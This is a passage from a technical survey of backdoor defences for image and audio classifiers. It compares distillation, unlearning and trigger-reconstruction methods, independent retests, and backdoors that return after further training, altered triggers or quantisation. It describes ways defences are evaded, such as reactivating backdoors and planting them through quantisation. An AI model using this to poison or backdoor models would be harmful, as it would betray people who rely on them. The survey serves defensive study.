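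$$\mathcal L_{\text{total}}=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\mathcal L_{CE}(F_S(x),y)+\beta\sum_{l}\mathcal L_{\text{NAD}}^l\Big]$$

$D$ is the clean data, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the distillation. The defender has no triggered images, so the student is never trained on the teacher's response to one. Any effect on the backdoor must come indirectly from matching the maps on clean images.

Li and colleagues tested neural attention distillation (NAD) with 5% of the training data against five attacks on CIFAR-10 and one on traffic signs. It reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 99.04% to 7.22%, while clean accuracy fell from 83.50% to 80.83%. Plain fine-tuning, which NAD uses to make its teacher, left an average ASR of 37.36%, so the student was less vulnerable to the attacks than such a teacher. NAD did worst against the Trojan attack, where the ASR was still 19.63%.

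These figures may be optimistic, because Li and colleagues chose a different $\beta$ for each attack, which a defender facing an unknown backdoor could not do. In later tests, Zheng and colleagues measured an average ASR of 4.30% after NAD on CIFAR-10 but 62.13% on Tiny ImageNet. Zhu and colleagues also found that NAD behaved much like plain fine-tuning, with an ASR above 70% for SSBA and the low-frequency trigger.

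Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, argue that NAD misses the relations between attention maps of different orders because it compares only maps of the same order. Their version also transfers those relations. They report that it lowers the ASR by up to 94.85% compared with NAD, which is the best case over six attacks. The section on graph models covers distillation for GNNs, which have no image grid for an attention map.

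### Unlearning

#### I-BAU

Neural Cleanse reconstructs a trigger once and then trains the model to ignore it. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, combine the search and the training in one problem with two levels:

$$\min_w\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le r}\;H(\delta,w),\qquad H(\delta,w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_w(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

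The inner level looks for the single pattern $\delta$, no larger than $r$, that causes the most errors when added to every clean image. The outer level changes the weights so that the model classifies the images correctly despite the pattern. The defender does not need to know the target label, because the pattern may cause any kind of error.

A simple algorithm would alternate between the two levels and treat $\delta$ as fixed while it updates the weights. But the worst pattern depends on the weights, so the full gradient has a second part:

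$$\frac{dH}{dw}=\frac{\partial H}{\partial w}+\Big(\frac{d\delta^*}{dw}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial H}{\partial\delta}$$

where $\delta^*$ is the pattern that the search has found. If the search had reached an exact maximum within the size limit, $\partial H/\partial\delta$ would be zero and the second part would vanish. A search that stops early leaves a remainder. The method, called I-BAU, includes this part by means of an implicit hypergradient. It obtains $d\delta^*/dw$ from the equation that holds at the optimum, which avoids tracing back through every step of the search.

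Zeng and colleagues compared I-BAU with six other defences on eleven attacks and two datasets, and found that it matched or beat the best of them. On CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues found that it left an average ASR of 5.73% and lowered clean accuracy by three percentage points. It worked even on the WaNet warp (0.88% ASR) and an input-specific attack (8.92%), although no single added pattern can represent either trigger. On Tiny ImageNet, however, the average ASR was still 60.54%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the larger images make I-BAU's two-level optimisation problem harder to solve.

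#### Reconstructing the effect of the trigger

Iwahana and colleagues search the network's last hidden layer instead of the pixels. A trigger-activated change is the average change in a neuron's output when the trigger is added to the input. Zheng and colleagues had introduced this quantity to check that CLP's high bounds belong to channels that respond to the trigger. A defender can't measure it without the trigger, so Iwahana and colleagues estimate it. For each class $k$, they look for the shortest vector $s_k$ that moves every clean image into that class when added to its representation $\hat x_i$ in the last hidden layer:

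$$\min_{s_k}\;\tfrac12\lVert s_k\rVert_2^2\quad\text{with}\quad(w_k-w_j)^{\top}(\hat x_i+s_k)\ge0\;\text{ for every image } i \text{ and every class } j\ne k$$

where $w_j$ holds the final layer's weights for class $j$. With only two classes, the answer is easy to calculate. If the image furthest from class $k$ trails by a margin of 3, and $w_k-w_j$ has length 1.5, the shortest shift has length $3/1.5=2$. With more classes the problem remains convex, so the solver cannot get stuck in a poor local solution, as Neural Cleanse's search sometimes does.

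The shift towards the target class should be unusually short. The method standardises the shift lengths across classes and picks the class whose standardised length falls below a threshold, which was −2.0 for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs and −3.5 for Tiny ImageNet. In the backdoored models, the target class always scored below the threshold. But the lowest class in a clean Tiny ImageNet model scored −2.45, so the CIFAR-10 threshold would have flagged it. The defender then fine-tunes the model to give the correct label both for $\hat x_i$ and for $\hat x_i$ plus the target's shift.

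Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, Iwahana and colleagues' method reduced the average attack success rate from 99.71% to 2.43%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.73% to 92.24%. The highest remaining attack success rate was 10.88%, for BadNets. The method assumes a single target class, and they leave backdoors with several targets to future work.

#### Prototype-guided defence

Amula, Samavedam and colleagues, in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation*, also work with directions inside the network. They represent each class by a prototype, the average activity that its clean images produce in one layer, usually the last convolutional one. For an image of class $c$, the forbidden direction is $V_c=P_t-P_c$, which points from the prototype of its own class to that of the target class $t$. Fine-tuning then minimises

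$$\mathcal L_o+\lambda\,\frac{\nabla\mathcal L_p\cdot V_c}{\lVert\nabla\mathcal L_p\rVert\,\lVert V_c\rVert},\qquad \mathcal L_p=\lVert f(x)-P_c\rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal L_o$ is the ordinary classification loss, $f(x)$ is the layer's activity for image $x$, and $\lambda$ is 10. With respect to the activity, the gradient of $\mathcal L_p$ points from the prototype towards the image. The added term is therefore high when an image deviates from its class in the direction of the target.

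The basic method gets the target label from Neural Cleanse, which rarely finds the right target for complex triggers such as WaNet's. A variant that does not need this label treats each class in turn as the target, and its results were close to the basic method's.

Amula and colleagues poisoned only 1% of the training data in most of their experiments, compared with the 10% common in other papers, and found that this made backdoors harder to remove. Averaged over four datasets, their prototype method left an ASR of 4.92% for blended triggers and 6.99% for the Trojan attack, while FT-SAM left 61.63% and 68.86%. Part of this gap may come from the learning rate, which they report as 0.0001 for all their experiments, a hundredth of the rate Zhu and colleagues used for FT-SAM. On Tiny ImageNet, the prototype method left an ASR of 14% to 21%, and accuracy fell from about 57% to between 41% and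 48%.

The paper also tests ordinary objects as triggers. In a face-recognition model with ten people, sunglasses activated the backdoor 86.19% of the time before cleaning and 4.97% afterwards. Clean accuracy fell from 93.33% to 71.67%, a loss many users would not accept. FT-SAM kept accuracy at 89.35%, but sunglasses still activated the backdoor 25.97% of the time.

### Results under shared conditions

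Two papers compare several methods on the same models, with the same clean data, 5% of the training set. Each cell gives average ASR, then average clean accuracy, in per cent. The two left columns come from Zhu and colleagues, who proposed FT-SAM. The two right columns come from Iwahana and colleagues, who proposed the method in the last row.

| Method | CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet, PreAct-ResNet18 | Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 |
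|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.71 / 91.24 | 89.64 / 56.35 | 98.95 / 94.23 | 99.54 / 92.20 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 38.81 / 91.83 | 41.76 / 55.75 | not tested | not tested |
| FT-SAM | 2.47 / 92.10 | 1.16 / 52.18 | 34.09 / 94.57 | 6.46 / 90.25 |
| Fine-Pruning | 21.72 / 92.14 | 21.04 / 48.23 | 65.36 / 94.83 | 13.63 / 91.39 |
| ANP | 30.12 / 90.80 | 14.05 / 42.27 | 59.39 / 84.20 | 24.96 / 33.81 |
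| CLP (no data) | not tested | not tested | 51.96 / 80.75 | 9.77 / 50.41 |
| NAD | 23.69 / 91.49 | 25.02 / 49.05 | not tested | not tested |
| I-BAU | 5.73 / 88.19 | 60.54 / 52.42 | not tested | not tested |
| Reconstructed change | not tested | not tested | 2.39 / 93.94 | 1.73 / 89.40 |

ANP and CLP did far worse here than in their inventors' own tests, especially on ResNet-50, where they ruined the classifier. Both rely on thresholds that their inventors set mainly on ResNet-18. FT-SAM is more consistent, but its average on traffic signs combines very different outcomes, from complete removal of some backdoors to no effect on a simple patch. These averages don't measure whether a removed backdoor can return, a problem covered in the section on weighing the reported success on images.

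### What each method needs

These methods all passed their main tests on image classifiers, but few of their formulas involve pixels. Yu and colleagues describe fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and CLP as independent of the data type and easy to adapt. The section on audio models reports how such methods performed on speech. The requirements below determine whether a method can run on another model. The amounts of data are those used in the image experiments.

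| Method | Clean, labelled data | Requirements for the model and its inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1% to 10% of the training set | Any model that the defender can train further |
| FT-SAM | 1% to 10% | The same, plus a suitable limit $\rho$ on the weight changes |
| Fine-Pruning | 1% to 5% | A late layer with enough separate neurons, whose activity the defender can measure |
| ANP | 1% to 5% | Neurons that the defender can mask one by one; with batch normalisation, access to its scale and shift |
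| CLP | None | Layers whose bounds follow from fixed weights, with at least 11 channels each for $u=3$ |
| IMS | 2 to 100 examples per class | Channels that the defender can mask, and continuous inputs that can be altered in small steps |
| NAD | 1% to 5% | Inner layers with several channels at each position, so that the defender can draw an attention map |
| I-BAU | 5% | Continuous inputs of a fixed size, so that one pattern can be added to all of them |
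| Reconstructed change | 5% | A linear final layer, preferably with at least as many inputs as there are classes, and a single target class |
| Prototype-guided defence | About 5% | An inner layer where each class has a meaningful average, and the target label or time to try every class |

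## Weighing the reported success on images

Most of the figures so far come from researchers who tested their own defence, with attacks and settings they chose. Many methods did worse when other groups reran them. Some cleaned models passed the usual tests but responded to the trigger again after a little more training.

### What researchers test on

In November 2025, Abad and colleagues published a survey of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences. They collected the 181 defence papers that appeared between 2018 and 2025 at nine leading conferences, four on security and five on AI. They added Fine-Pruning and the run-time filter STRIP, which appeared elsewhere, because so many papers compare against them.

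Most of the research is on images, although work on text has become more common since 2022. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. According to the survey's conclusion, 73% use *only* MNIST or CIFAR-10, but most papers use three datasets, so the weaker claim is more plausible. BadNets and blended triggers are the most common attacks, and the five most popular all date from 2021 or earlier.

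About 58% of the papers consider an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). Only about 5% report how long the defence takes to run. Most do not discuss what the defence does to a model without a backdoor, which matters to anyone who cleans a model as a precaution.

The survey also lists 140 defences with results on one type of data and 20 with results on several. Researchers tried a larger share of the methods that act on the model's parameters on several data types (14 of 76, or 18%) than of those that act on inputs (4 of 72, or 6%) or features (3 of 36, or 8%). Some methods belong to more than one group.

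These figures show only where researchers tried a method, not whether it worked there, though Abad and colleagues take them as a sign that parameter methods apply more broadly. Every neural network has weights, so a method that changes weights will often run on a text model with few alterations, while a method that masks pixels will not. Researchers may also leave out a data type on which their method failed. "Several" may mean only images and text, so the count is weak evidence about audio or graphs.

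### The retests

Abad and colleagues also reran 16 defences that had public code, using the code's default settings. They tested them on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K with five attacks and four architectures. Three architectures were convolutional, and the fourth was a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. They ran over 3,000 experiments, which took more than 170 days of computing time.

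The table shows some of the results for models trained on 5% poisoned data, averaged over attacks and architectures. Each cell except those in the last column gives ASR, then clean accuracy, in per cent. The last column gives clean accuracy after the defence was applied to models with no backdoor, first on CIFAR-100 and then on ImageNet-1K.

| Defence | When it acts | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K | No backdoor |
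|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | On the finished model | 20.5 / 61.8 | 50.0 / 0.1 | 68.3; 0.1 |
| I-BAU | On the finished model | 25.9 / 38.6 | 4.4 / 1.7 | 39.6; 1.2 |
| AIBD | On the finished model | 17.4 / 2.8 | no result | 3.6; no result |
| BadExpert | At run time | 87.9 / 82.2 | 69.0 / 76.9 | 82.4; 78.7 |
| PDB | During training | 22.0 / 62.2 | no result | 71.6; no result |
| Trap and Replace | During training | 17.9 / 53.3 | 11.0 / 14.4 | 55.3; 14.7 |
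| Meta-Sift | Before training | 47.5 / 12.2 | 0.5 / 71.1 | 12.6; 70.9 |

For comparison, undefended models without a backdoor averaged about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet-1K. The attacks that worked on each dataset had an average attack success rate (ASR) of about 74% before any defence.

On CIFAR-100, NAD and PDB gave the best combination of low ASR and high clean accuracy. They brought the ASR down to 1% or less against patches and similar simple triggers, but their average ASRs are much higher because they did badly against harder attacks such as the clean-label attack Narcissus. I-BAU halved clean accuracy even on models without a backdoor, and AIBD left the classifier nearly useless.

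Only Meta-Sift worked well on ImageNet-1K. It picks out clean examples from the training data, so someone who has only downloaded a model cannot use it. NAD and I-BAU, which that person could use, reduced accuracy on clean images to almost zero. NAD's accuracy of 0.1% is the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. After NAD, the ASR was 50% even for models that had never had a backdoor, which suggests that each model gave every image the same label, and that this was the target label for about half of the models.

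A user who measured clean accuracy would notice a collapse like this. BadExpert's failure is harder to spot because the defense preserved clean accuracy while letting most triggered images through.

Results also depended on the architecture. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace reduced the ASR to about 7% on a convolutional DenseNet-121, but only to about 51% on the vision transformer. On MNIST, many defences that preserved clean accuracy on the convolutional networks lowered it considerably on the transformer. Meta-Sift did well on all four architectures on ImageNet-1K, so a transformer is not always harder to defend.

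To test diagnosis, Abad and colleagues poisoned ten models, using MNIST and CIFAR-100, and checked whether Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN would identify them. Across different architectures, the three methods caught successful BadNets attacks and AdvDoor, which uses one adversarial pattern for all images. They missed Narcissus on CIFAR-100. UNICORN could not process MNIST's greyscale images without changes to its code. On average, the methods did slightly better on ResNet-18 than on the other architectures, and ResNets are also the networks that the surveyed papers use most. Four of BAN's five inventors also co-wrote the survey, so this was not an independent test of BAN. The description mentions no clean models, which are needed to measure a false-alarm rate.

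The result of a single run can also be misleading. Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, with a patch trigger in 0.5% of the training data. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but for more than half of them the attack success rate varied widely from run to run.

These retests have clear limits. They cover images only, and 16 defences out of 183. Abad and colleagues also acknowledge that using the default settings probably underestimated several of the defences. Many of those settings came from work on small images, and a competent user who saw accuracy fall to 0.1% would try a lower learning rate. The retests therefore show how the methods perform without tuning, not the best they can do. That is still useful to know, because a user who doesn't have the trigger can tune for clean accuracy but not for ASR. (The section on testing whether a defence carries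 over to a new data type discusses the survey's score for consistency across datasets.)

### BackdoorBench on the same questions

BackdoorBench gives a second set of results under shared conditions. Wu, Chen and colleagues, in the *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"* (2022), describe 8,000 evaluations from its first edition, which paired eight attacks with nine defences. The evaluations used five convolutional architectures and four image datasets, of which Tiny ImageNet was the hardest.

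They did not tune each defence for each attack either. Where the original paper recommended a setting, they used it. Otherwise they searched for a value that roughly reproduced the published result in one case, then kept it for the rest. They argue that extensive tuning would make the comparison less meaningful, because a real user has no rule for choosing the best values. They did make some adjustments for larger datasets, such as giving Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), a defence that acts during training, its own training schedule on Tiny ImageNet, where it worked well against every attack. In the survey, ABL ran with its default settings on ImageNet-1K, and clean accuracy fell to 0.2% or less on every set of poisoned models. The datasets differ too, so the settings may explain only part of the gap.

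Both projects found that results on one dataset poorly predict results on another. In BackdoorBench, ANP worked well against all the attacks on CIFAR-10, but its results and those of most other defences varied considerably across datasets. Wu and colleagues did not run ANP on their version of VGG-19 because that network lacks batch normalisation, and ANP's inventors had advised against using the method on such networks.

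Neural Cleanse was unreliable across five runs that differed only in the random seed. In some runs, the search found the backdoor and the repair then sharply reduced the attack success rate. In others, the search missed the backdoor and the attack success rate stayed high, so the average over the runs describes neither outcome.

A backdoor can be easier to remove when more of the data is poisoned. For some pairs of attack and defence, the ASR after cleaning rose with the share of poisoned data and then dropped steeply. Similarly, in the survey's figures for NAD on CIFAR-100, the ASR was 32% to 33% with 0.5% or 1% poisoned data, but 20.5% with 5%. A paper that tests only the common 10% rate may therefore miss the harder cases.

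### Backdoors that return after further training

A low ASR means the trigger no longer works, but the model may still contain most of what it needs to respond to the trigger. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* by cleaning CIFAR-10 models and then training them for five more epochs on 1,000 images, of which one to ten, depending on the attack, carried the trigger and the target label.

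The next table gives the average ASR over four attacks before and after this extra training, on ResNet-18 with 5% poisoned data. FST is a fine-tuning method that resets the model's final layer.

| Model | Average ASR before | Average ASR after | Lowest ASR after, for any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Cleaned using the real trigger | 1.3% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| ANP | 1.5% | 83.9% | 54.9% |
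| I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% | 94.0% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% | 72.2% |
| FST | 0.7% | 93.9% | 85.5% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 92.1% | 68.6% |

The first row makes the result convincing. Training on the same few images did not create a backdoor in a model that had never had one, so the cleaned models must have kept something from their earlier training. Min and colleagues used very few triggered images because as few as ten with a patch would have raised the ASR of a clean CIFAR-10 model considerably. The backdoor did not always return so completely. On ResNet-50, models cleaned with I-BAU reached an ASR of only 18% for the patch trigger and 24% for the clean-label attack.

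The attacker has to influence the model's training a second time for this to happen. That would be difficult if the user cleans the model and does not train it further, but easier if the user later fine-tunes it on data from an untrusted source. Measuring the attack success rate right after cleaning would not detect this risk.

Min and colleagues looked for an explanation by mixing the weights of the backdoored model, $W_0$, with those of the cleaned one, $W_1$:

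$$W_t=(1-t)\,W_0+t\,W_1$$

The mixture is the cleaned model at $t=1$ and the backdoored one at $t=0$. As $t$ decreased from 1, the ASR for models cleaned by the ordinary methods rose above 20% by around the halfway point. For the model cleaned with the real trigger, the ASR was still at or below 2% there, and it remained low until over 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored model. Ordinary cleaning apparently stops soon after the trigger has stopped working, when a small step back towards the backdoored model would restore it.

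Their own method, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), therefore trains the model to behave correctly even after a step back towards the backdoored weights:

$$\min_W\;\mathcal L\Big(W+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\lVert W_0-W\rVert_2}\Big)$$

Here $\rho$ is the length of the step. The loss $\mathcal L$ covers clean images and the altered images that BTI-DBF produces, all with correct labels. In the table's setting, PAM's average ASR was 2.2% after cleaning and 4.6% after the extra training, while clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.7%. On Tiny ImageNet, the ASR rose to 7.5%. Min and colleagues used different values of $\rho$ for different attacks on CIFAR-10, which a user facing an unknown backdoor couldn't do. However, they report that the results changed little once $\rho$ was above 0.3.

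### Altered triggers

An attacker who cannot influence the weights can still change the trigger. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, added a small computed change to the original trigger and tested the altered trigger on cleaned models. When the attacker knew the cleaned model's weights, the ASR was 76.94 percentage points higher with the altered trigger than with the original, over seven attacks and six defences on CIFAR-10. With only query access, the difference was 42.95 points.

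These numbers seem to show that the backdoors had survived. But a small computed change can also fool an honestly trained model. Zhu, Liang and Wu ran the same attack on models that had never had a backdoor, with these results:

| Network and dataset | Weights known: never backdoored | Weights known: cleaned | Queries only: never backdoored | Queries only: cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00% | 93.92% | 56.98% | 59.93% |
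| PreAct-ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.76% | 71.04% | 14.02% | 40.81% |
| PreAct-ResNet18, traffic signs | 53.33% | 67.14% | 50.87% | 61.81% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80% | 85.15% | 43.60% | 51.04% |

On CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18, the attack worked nearly as well on models without a backdoor, so most of its success there comes from an ordinary weakness to adversarial examples. The difference between cleaned models and models without a backdoor is much larger on Tiny ImageNet, at 31 points when the attack used known weights and 27 when it used queries. The cleaned models were more vulnerable in every setting, but the headline figure of 77 points greatly overstates how much the old backdoor contributed.

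Min and colleagues tried a similar attack with changes tailored to each input. It raised the attack success rate on cleaned models by 66 points on average but had little effect on models that never had a backdoor. This difference is partly by design. The first version of the attack also fooled models without a backdoor, so they added a penalty for changes that worked on a model cleaned with the real trigger.

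Zhu, Liang and Wu also measured how much of the backdoor remained inside each cleaned model. They picked the neurons that responded most to the trigger in the backdoored model, and compared these neurons' activity on triggered images across models. In each layer, the score is

$$\frac{S_{D,A}-S_{C,A}}{1-S_{C,A}}$$

where $S_{D,A}$ is the similarity between the cleaned and the backdoored model, and $S_{C,A}$ is the similarity between a never-backdoored model and the backdoored one. If these are 0.85 and 0.40, the score is $0.45/0.60=0.75$. The average over layers is 0 for a clean model and 1 for the original backdoored one. Many cleaned models scored high even though their ASR was near zero, and higher scores usually went with a more successful altered trigger. But a cleaned model starts from the backdoored model's weights, while the clean reference model has its own training run. Some of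 the similarity may therefore come from that shared starting point and have nothing to do with the backdoor.

### Alternative triggers

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, looked for triggers that do not resemble the original. They measured the average shift that the original trigger causes in a model's features, then searched for a small change to each picture that produces a similar shift and the target label. They call these changes alternative triggers.

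BAN, which can repair models as well as diagnose them, cut the ASR of the original triggers to between 9% and 21% on CIFAR-10, but the alternative triggers still worked on 74% to 87% of images. After NAD, the original triggers had an ASR of 8% to 10%, about chance, while the alternative triggers reached 63% to 85%. Fine-tuning on images with the real trigger and correct labels did not reliably stop the alternative triggers either.

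It is unclear how much of this depends on the backdoor. Abad, Franch and colleagues confirmed that the original triggers had no effect on clean models, but they don't report searching for alternative triggers on those models. Their search computes a separate change for each image, so it has more freedom than the single change that Zhu, Liang and Wu used, which still fooled clean CIFAR-10 models 85% of the time. The search also explicitly rewards matching the backdoor's features, so finding that match doesn't show that the alternative triggers rely on the backdoor. An ordinary adversarial attack aimed at the target label had a similar success rate and produced a similar shift in features.

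This would also explain an apparent conflict with the retraining experiment, in which models cleaned with the real trigger did not relearn the backdoor. The cleaning may have removed the backdoor but left the ordinary weakness to adversarial examples. To tell a backdoor from this weakness, researchers would have to run the same search on models that never had a backdoor.

Alternative triggers make diagnosis easier because the defender does not have to recover the original pattern. But they also mean that, after cleaning, a low ASR for one trigger, real or reconstructed, does not rule out other working triggers, as with the pruned Trojan Square model.

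### Models at lower numerical precision

Users often quantise a model to save memory and time, converting its weights from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit integers. A simple version rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step size, which is the largest absolute weight divided by 127. If the largest weight is 1.27, the step size is 0.01 and a weight of 0.3141 becomes 0.31. With 4 bits, the divisor is 7, the step size is 0.181, and the same weight becomes 0.363.

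In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) tested five defences on two backdoored ResNet-18 models, one for CIFAR-10 and one for traffic signs, each with a small white square as the trigger. They report that converting the models to 8 bits reduced every defence's detection rate to zero, while the attack success rate stayed above 99%.

The study shows only that one method failed on two converted models with one kind of trigger. Before the conversion, the defences had detected just 2 backdoors in 10 attempts, both with Neural Cleanse. The other four defences had detected none, so the conversion could not lower their detection rate. Three of them (Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures and STRIP) look for poisoned or triggered examples but were given only clean ones.

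Even that failure may have occurred because Neural Cleanse received no gradient from the classifier. On the original CIFAR-10 model, it found a trigger of size 215.6 for the target class, compared with a median of 282.1. After conversion, every class had a trigger of exactly 27.9. Pandey and Ye suggest that rounding made the loss too uneven for the search to follow, but the search would also produce identical sizes if it received no gradient and simply shrank the mask. The 4-bit test supports the missing-gradient explanation. In that test, Pandey and Ye rounded the weights more coarsely but ran the model with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and Neural Cleanse still detected the traffic-sign backdoor. It missed the one on CIFAR-10, where 4-bit rounding had cut clean accuracy from 90.8% to 52.7%.

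An earlier study, *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021), also found that ABS and MNTD failed to detect backdoors in converted models. It attributes the failures mainly to both detectors being designed for 32-bit models. MNTD, for example, is sensitive to how the defender obtains the logits.

Pandey and Ye recommend running defences before conversion. This is sensible but not sufficient, because an attacker can design a backdoor that stays dormant until conversion. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) also describes an attack that uses the conversion itself to plant a backdoor, without any retraining, and reaches an ASR of nearly 100% even at 8 bits. A user should therefore check the converted model as well. Turning its integers back into floating-point numbers first should allow methods that need gradients to run.

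### What to ask of an image result

Before relying on a published result, a reader should look for answers to these questions:

- Did anyone other than the inventors run the defence, and who chose its settings? If the settings differ by attack, the result assumes knowledge that a user won't have.
- How close are the dataset and architecture to the user's own? Success on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet says little about a model with 1,000 classes or a transformer.
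- Which triggers and poisoning rates did the researchers try? A useful test includes at least one clean-label attack, one input-specific attack, a poisoning rate of 1% or less, and an attacker who knows the defence.
- For a diagnosis, how many clean models did the researchers test? If a method flags none of 20, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%. With none of 60, the limit is about 6%.
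- For a cleaning method, does the paper report clean accuracy and robust accuracy next to ASR, and what happens to a model that had no backdoor?
- How much do the results vary between runs? For a method that sometimes succeeds completely and sometimes fails, the share of failures is more informative than the average ASR.
- Does the backdoor stay away after further training, and do altered triggers work better on the cleaned model than on one that never had a backdoor?
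- Did the researchers test the model in the form in which the user will run it, including its numerical precision?

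## Applying these defences to audio models

Researchers have tested far fewer model-level defences on audio than on images. In *Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning for Backdoor Defense in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Zhou, Lin and Liu (2025) write that they know of only one cleaning method adapted to audio, Fine-Pruning. *SpeechGuard* (Xin and Lv, 2026), a 2024 conference paper posted in July 2026, says that image defences may work equally well on speech but still need validation there. SpeechGuard itself, like STEP, is a run-time detector, not a model-level defence.

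MNTD and MM-BD both did well at detecting backdoors in speech-command models, but only against triggers that were simple added sounds. Most of the newer evidence is about removing backdoors.

### Choices to make before running an image method

Fine-tuning and pruning need only clean recordings, so the defender does not have to guess what form the trigger takes. Searching for a trigger requires several decisions.

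One choice is whether to search for triggers in the waveform or the spectrogram. Any change to the waveform produces a sound that someone could play. Neural Cleanse needs less adaptation to search a spectrogram, which is more like an image, but it may return a spectrogram that no sound could produce, because neighbouring time slices overlap and share readings. The choice also affects which triggers count as small. For example, a steady hum changes every reading in the waveform but appears as a single thin line in the spectrogram.

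The defender also has to use the model's own sampling rate. A recording sampled 16,000 times a second can only represent frequencies up to 8,000 Hz, so converting recordings to that rate removes any ultrasonic trigger. The search would then miss a backdoor that still works in a system that uses a higher sampling rate.

Recordings also differ in length, while a mask has a fixed size. The defender can cut or pad them, but at least one attack uses padding as its trigger. Neural Cleanse is also hard to apply to transcription models. It searches once for each class, but these models output sentences, and there is no finite list of sentences to go through.

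The hardest decision is what kind of change to look for. *GDBACK* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) describe a wide range of audio triggers, many of which don't add a sound.

| What carries the trigger | Example | Can one mask and pattern describe it? |
|---|---|---|
| An added sound | An ultrasonic tone, a siren or a typewriter click | Yes |
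| Timing | Speech slowed to 0.8 times its normal speed | No, because the readings shift along the recording |
| Frequency | Speech shifted to a higher pitch | No, because the change depends on what the person says |
| The speaker or the room | One person's voice, or the echo of one room | No, because it is a property of the whole recording |

A fixed mask can handle an added sound that works at any moment, because the sound also works at the position the mask covers. For the other kinds of trigger, the defender would need a more flexible description, perhaps a learned transformation like UNICORN's. The studies below do not test one.

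### Four attacks on a small speech-command network

Yu and colleagues made the broadest comparison in BackdoorMBTI, running the same defences on image, text and audio models. Their audio model has four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. It recognises 35 spoken commands from a standard collection of about 106,000 recordings.

Each of the four attacks poisoned 10% of the training data. Blend mixes a second sound into part of the recording, and the ultrasonic attack adds a tone too high for people to hear. The style attack applies an audio effect to the whole recording. DABA uses sounds that occur naturally in the background, so the backdoor may activate without the attacker doing anything.

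Each cell below gives the attack success rate (ASR), clean accuracy and robust accuracy, in that order, in per cent. ASR never means automatic speech recognition here, as it often does in speech papers.

| Attack | Before cleaning | After fine-tuning | After Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | 95.64 / 89.64 / 3.92 | 0.26 / 91.02 / 84.58 | 1.26 / 71.93 / 53.14 |
| Ultrasonic | 91.96 / 87.71 / 6.47 | 0.32 / 89.32 / 57.70 | 58.40 / 39.41 / 5.45 |
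| Style | 93.61 / 89.67 / 1.12 | 1.56 / 90.63 / 16.88 | 5.24 / 66.17 / 8.94 |
| DABA | 91.85 / 88.58 / 6.65 | 31.44 / 90.70 / 7.72 | 0.71 / 50.60 / 6.79 |

Plain fine-tuning did best, bringing the ASR below 2% for three of the four attacks and slightly raising clean accuracy for all four. DABA's ASR was still dangerous at 31.44%, and a user who checked only clean accuracy would not notice. Yu and colleagues do not state how much clean data fine-tuning used, so a user cannot tell how many recordings they would need to repeat the result.

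Fine-Pruning reduced clean accuracy by 18 to 48 percentage points. When it was used against the ultrasonic trigger, the resulting model recognised only 39% of ordinary commands, and the trigger still worked more than half the time.

#### Models that no longer obey the trigger but still fail

Robust accuracy is much less encouraging than ASR. After fine-tuning, the model with the style backdoor gave the target label to fewer than 2% of triggered recordings, but it recognised only 17% correctly and labelled 82% as some other wrong command. For DABA, 61% of triggered recordings were labelled as other wrong commands.

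This may be because cleaning left the model sensitive to the trigger, or because the trigger makes the speech hard for any model to recognise. Yu and colleagues don't report how well a model without a backdoor recognises the same triggered recordings, which would distinguish the two explanations.

They also trained each backdoored model on data with random noise in a quarter of the recordings, and on data with wrong labels for a quarter of them. For DABA, fine-tuning these two models reduced the ASR to 2.05% and 15.22%, but robust accuracy stayed at about 8% in both. Robust accuracy was equally low whether or not the backdoor still worked, so the background sound probably covers up the words.

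The ultrasonic trigger gives the opposite pattern. After fine-tuning, robust accuracy was 57.70% for the ordinary model and 62.76% for the one with wrong labels, so the commands were still recognisable. The model trained on noisy recordings reached only 8.55%, probably because of a fault in the cleaned model itself. Its ASR was just 0.09%, so a user who looked only at ASR would have thought it the best of the three.

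Fine-Pruning was also unstable across these variations. Its ASR for the ultrasonic trigger was 58.40% on the ordinary model, 19.81% with wrong labels and 0% with noise. For the style attack, its ASR was lowest on the ordinary model and highest with noise.

#### Why CLP had no effect

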